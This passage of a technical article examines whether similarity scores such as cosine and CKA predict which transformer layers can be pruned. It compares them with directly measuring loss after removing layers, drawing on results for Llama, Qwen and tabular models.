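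CKA's collapse on GSM8K also comes from removing a single layer, layer 31. This is the last layer in the model if numbering starts at 0, or the second-to-last if it starts at 1. Hinostroza and colleagues left such layers out of their analysis because they are obviously important, and a rule against removing them would have kept layer 31 in the model.

It is unclear why CKA rated layer 31 as unimportant. The first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B has a very large norm, which may have contributed. If it keeps CKA close to 1 between most adjacent layers, the ranking depends on tiny differences. Nobody has tested this by leaving out the first token and choosing again which layers to remove.

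The three choices differed little on the multiple-choice tests. Their MMLU scores were within one point of each other, while their GSM8K scores ranged from 5.8 to 57.1. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but a math solution takes many, and each depends on those before it. If every token had a 1% chance of making the solution wrong, only about 37% of 100-token solutions would be right. A damaged model can therefore score almost as well as the original on tests with short answers.

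The researchers removed three layers from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and the results do not show the same pattern. The table gives one average for the three multiple-choice tests and another for the three tasks with written answers.

| Score used | Layers removed | Multiple choice | Written answers | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | – | 81.0 | 40.6 | 60.8 |
| Cosine | 15, 16, 17 | 65.5 | 25.0 | 45.3 |
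| CKA | 4, 25, 27 | 75.3 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Edge-Edit | 14, 15, 16 | 63.9 | 23.6 | 43.7 |

The overall averages were within about two points of each other, but CKA was far ahead on multiple choice and far behind on written answers. Edge-Edit came last overall. GSM8K scores fell sharply with all three choices, from 80.4 for the unpruned model to 35.9 at best.

Sakajo and colleagues compared the pruned models, and many of the differences from cosine were statistically significant. Their tests account for chance variation in the test questions, but not in the choice of layers, which was based on only ten Wikipedia texts. A different ten might have swapped layers 23 and 27. Repeating the selection with many small samples would show how often each layer is chosen.

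The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the structural scores performed better than cosine similarity for pruning. The evidence better supports the later version, which calls the test exploratory and lists the inconsistent results among its limitations.

### Why geometry and function come apart

The effect of removing a layer depends on a direction that none of the similarity scores take into account. Suppose a layer adds the vector $u$ to a token. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss at that point, which gives the direction in which changing the token's vector would raise the loss fastest. For a small update, removing the layer changes the loss by approximately

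$$\Delta\text{loss}\approx -\,g\cdot u.$$

Cosine similarity depends on the length of the update $u$ and its angle to the stream. The loss depends on the angle between $u$ and $g$, and $g$ depends on the weights of all the later layers. Two updates can therefore have the same length and the same angle to the stream but affect the loss differently. If one lies along $g$ and the other is at a right angle to it, only the first affects the loss, at least to this approximation.

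The gradient-based method in the comparison above uses an estimate like $g\cdot u$. It did worse than cosine, probably because removing a whole layer is too large a change for a linear approximation. After the removal, every later layer receives a different input, and $g$ changes too.

Large changes without much effect also occur in trained models. Gong and colleagues followed the predictions of TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer for tabular data, through its layers. For 72.2% of the inputs, the predicted class settled early. The vectors of these inputs still changed substantially afterwards, and near the output they contracted markedly into fewer dimensions. Those changes may have affected the model's confidence, but they did not affect the predicted class.

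Two networks can also compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero, because some networks allow a feature to be rescaled without changing the output. For example, in a layer with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, multiplying one unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change what the next layer receives.

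Suppose two copies of a network have a layer with two uncorrelated units of equal variance. If we enlarge the first unit tenfold in one copy and the second unit tenfold in the other, and adjust the outgoing weights to match, both copies still compute exactly the same function. Their first units are perfectly correlated, and so are their second units. But each copy's variance now lies almost entirely along a different unit, and linear CKA between them is

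$$\frac{10^2+10^2}{100^2+1^2}=0.02.$$

With a factor of 100 it would be 0.0002.

Networks can therefore agree unit by unit and still get a very low score. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if the task is hard enough and the networks have no spare capacity, two networks that match up to a linear map and a shift at adjacent layers must also match unit by unit. In ReLU networks, the matched units can still differ in scale, each by a different factor, and linear CKA is sensitive to those differences.

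The rescaling example shows that a low CKA doesn't prove two networks compute different things. Because it compares two networks, it doesn't directly describe the input and output of one layer. The copied class in the earlier construction shows that a layer can still be necessary when the CKA is 1.

### Removing the layer and measuring the loss

The direct test is to pass a layer's input straight to the next layer, run the model and measure how much worse it performs. Hinostroza and colleagues express the loss as a share of the model's original score above chance. If a model scores 70% on a test with four options and falls to 40% without a layer, it has lost 30 of its 45 points above chance, so the layer's relevance is 0.67. A negative value means the model improved without the layer.

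This test answers the question only for the task measured. The poor results for perplexity and for accuracy on C4 show that damage on one kind of text can be a poor predictor of damage on another. A test's average can also hide which inputs lose accuracy. In TabPFN-3, the later layers improved accuracy more for inputs that were hard to tell apart from other classes than for clear-cut ones.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped layers in six models for tabular data and compared the effects with similarity heatmaps. Skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping most middle and later layers did little or none. This broadly fits the blocks of similar layers in the heatmaps. But when they read out a prediction after every layer, accuracy often dropped right after a skipped layer, then recovered as later layers compensated for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

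A harmless removal does not prove that the layer was idle, because other layers may compensate for its absence, which is called self-repair. This doesn't matter for pruning as long as the repair still works. But layers that are each harmless to remove alone may not be safe to remove together, because one may be compensating for the loss of another. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another.

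Testing every combination of layers to remove is not feasible, since there are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight of 32. A shorter method is to remove the layer that affects accuracy least, measure again, and repeat until eight are gone. This takes 228 evaluations, though it can miss the best combination. Cosine similarity can be computed for every layer in one pass over the data. Removing 25% of Llama 3 8B took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine and 4.6 hours with measured accuracy. The researchers estimate that using measured accuracy to remove half of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two high-end graphics processors, depending on the data.

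Cosine similarity could reduce the amount of testing by narrowing the list of candidates, but OLMo's layer 16 would have made that list. Each candidate still has to pass the removal test before any healing, on tasks that include long written answers. The final set of layers also needs to be tested as a group, on questions that weren't used to choose it, and compared with random sets of the same size.
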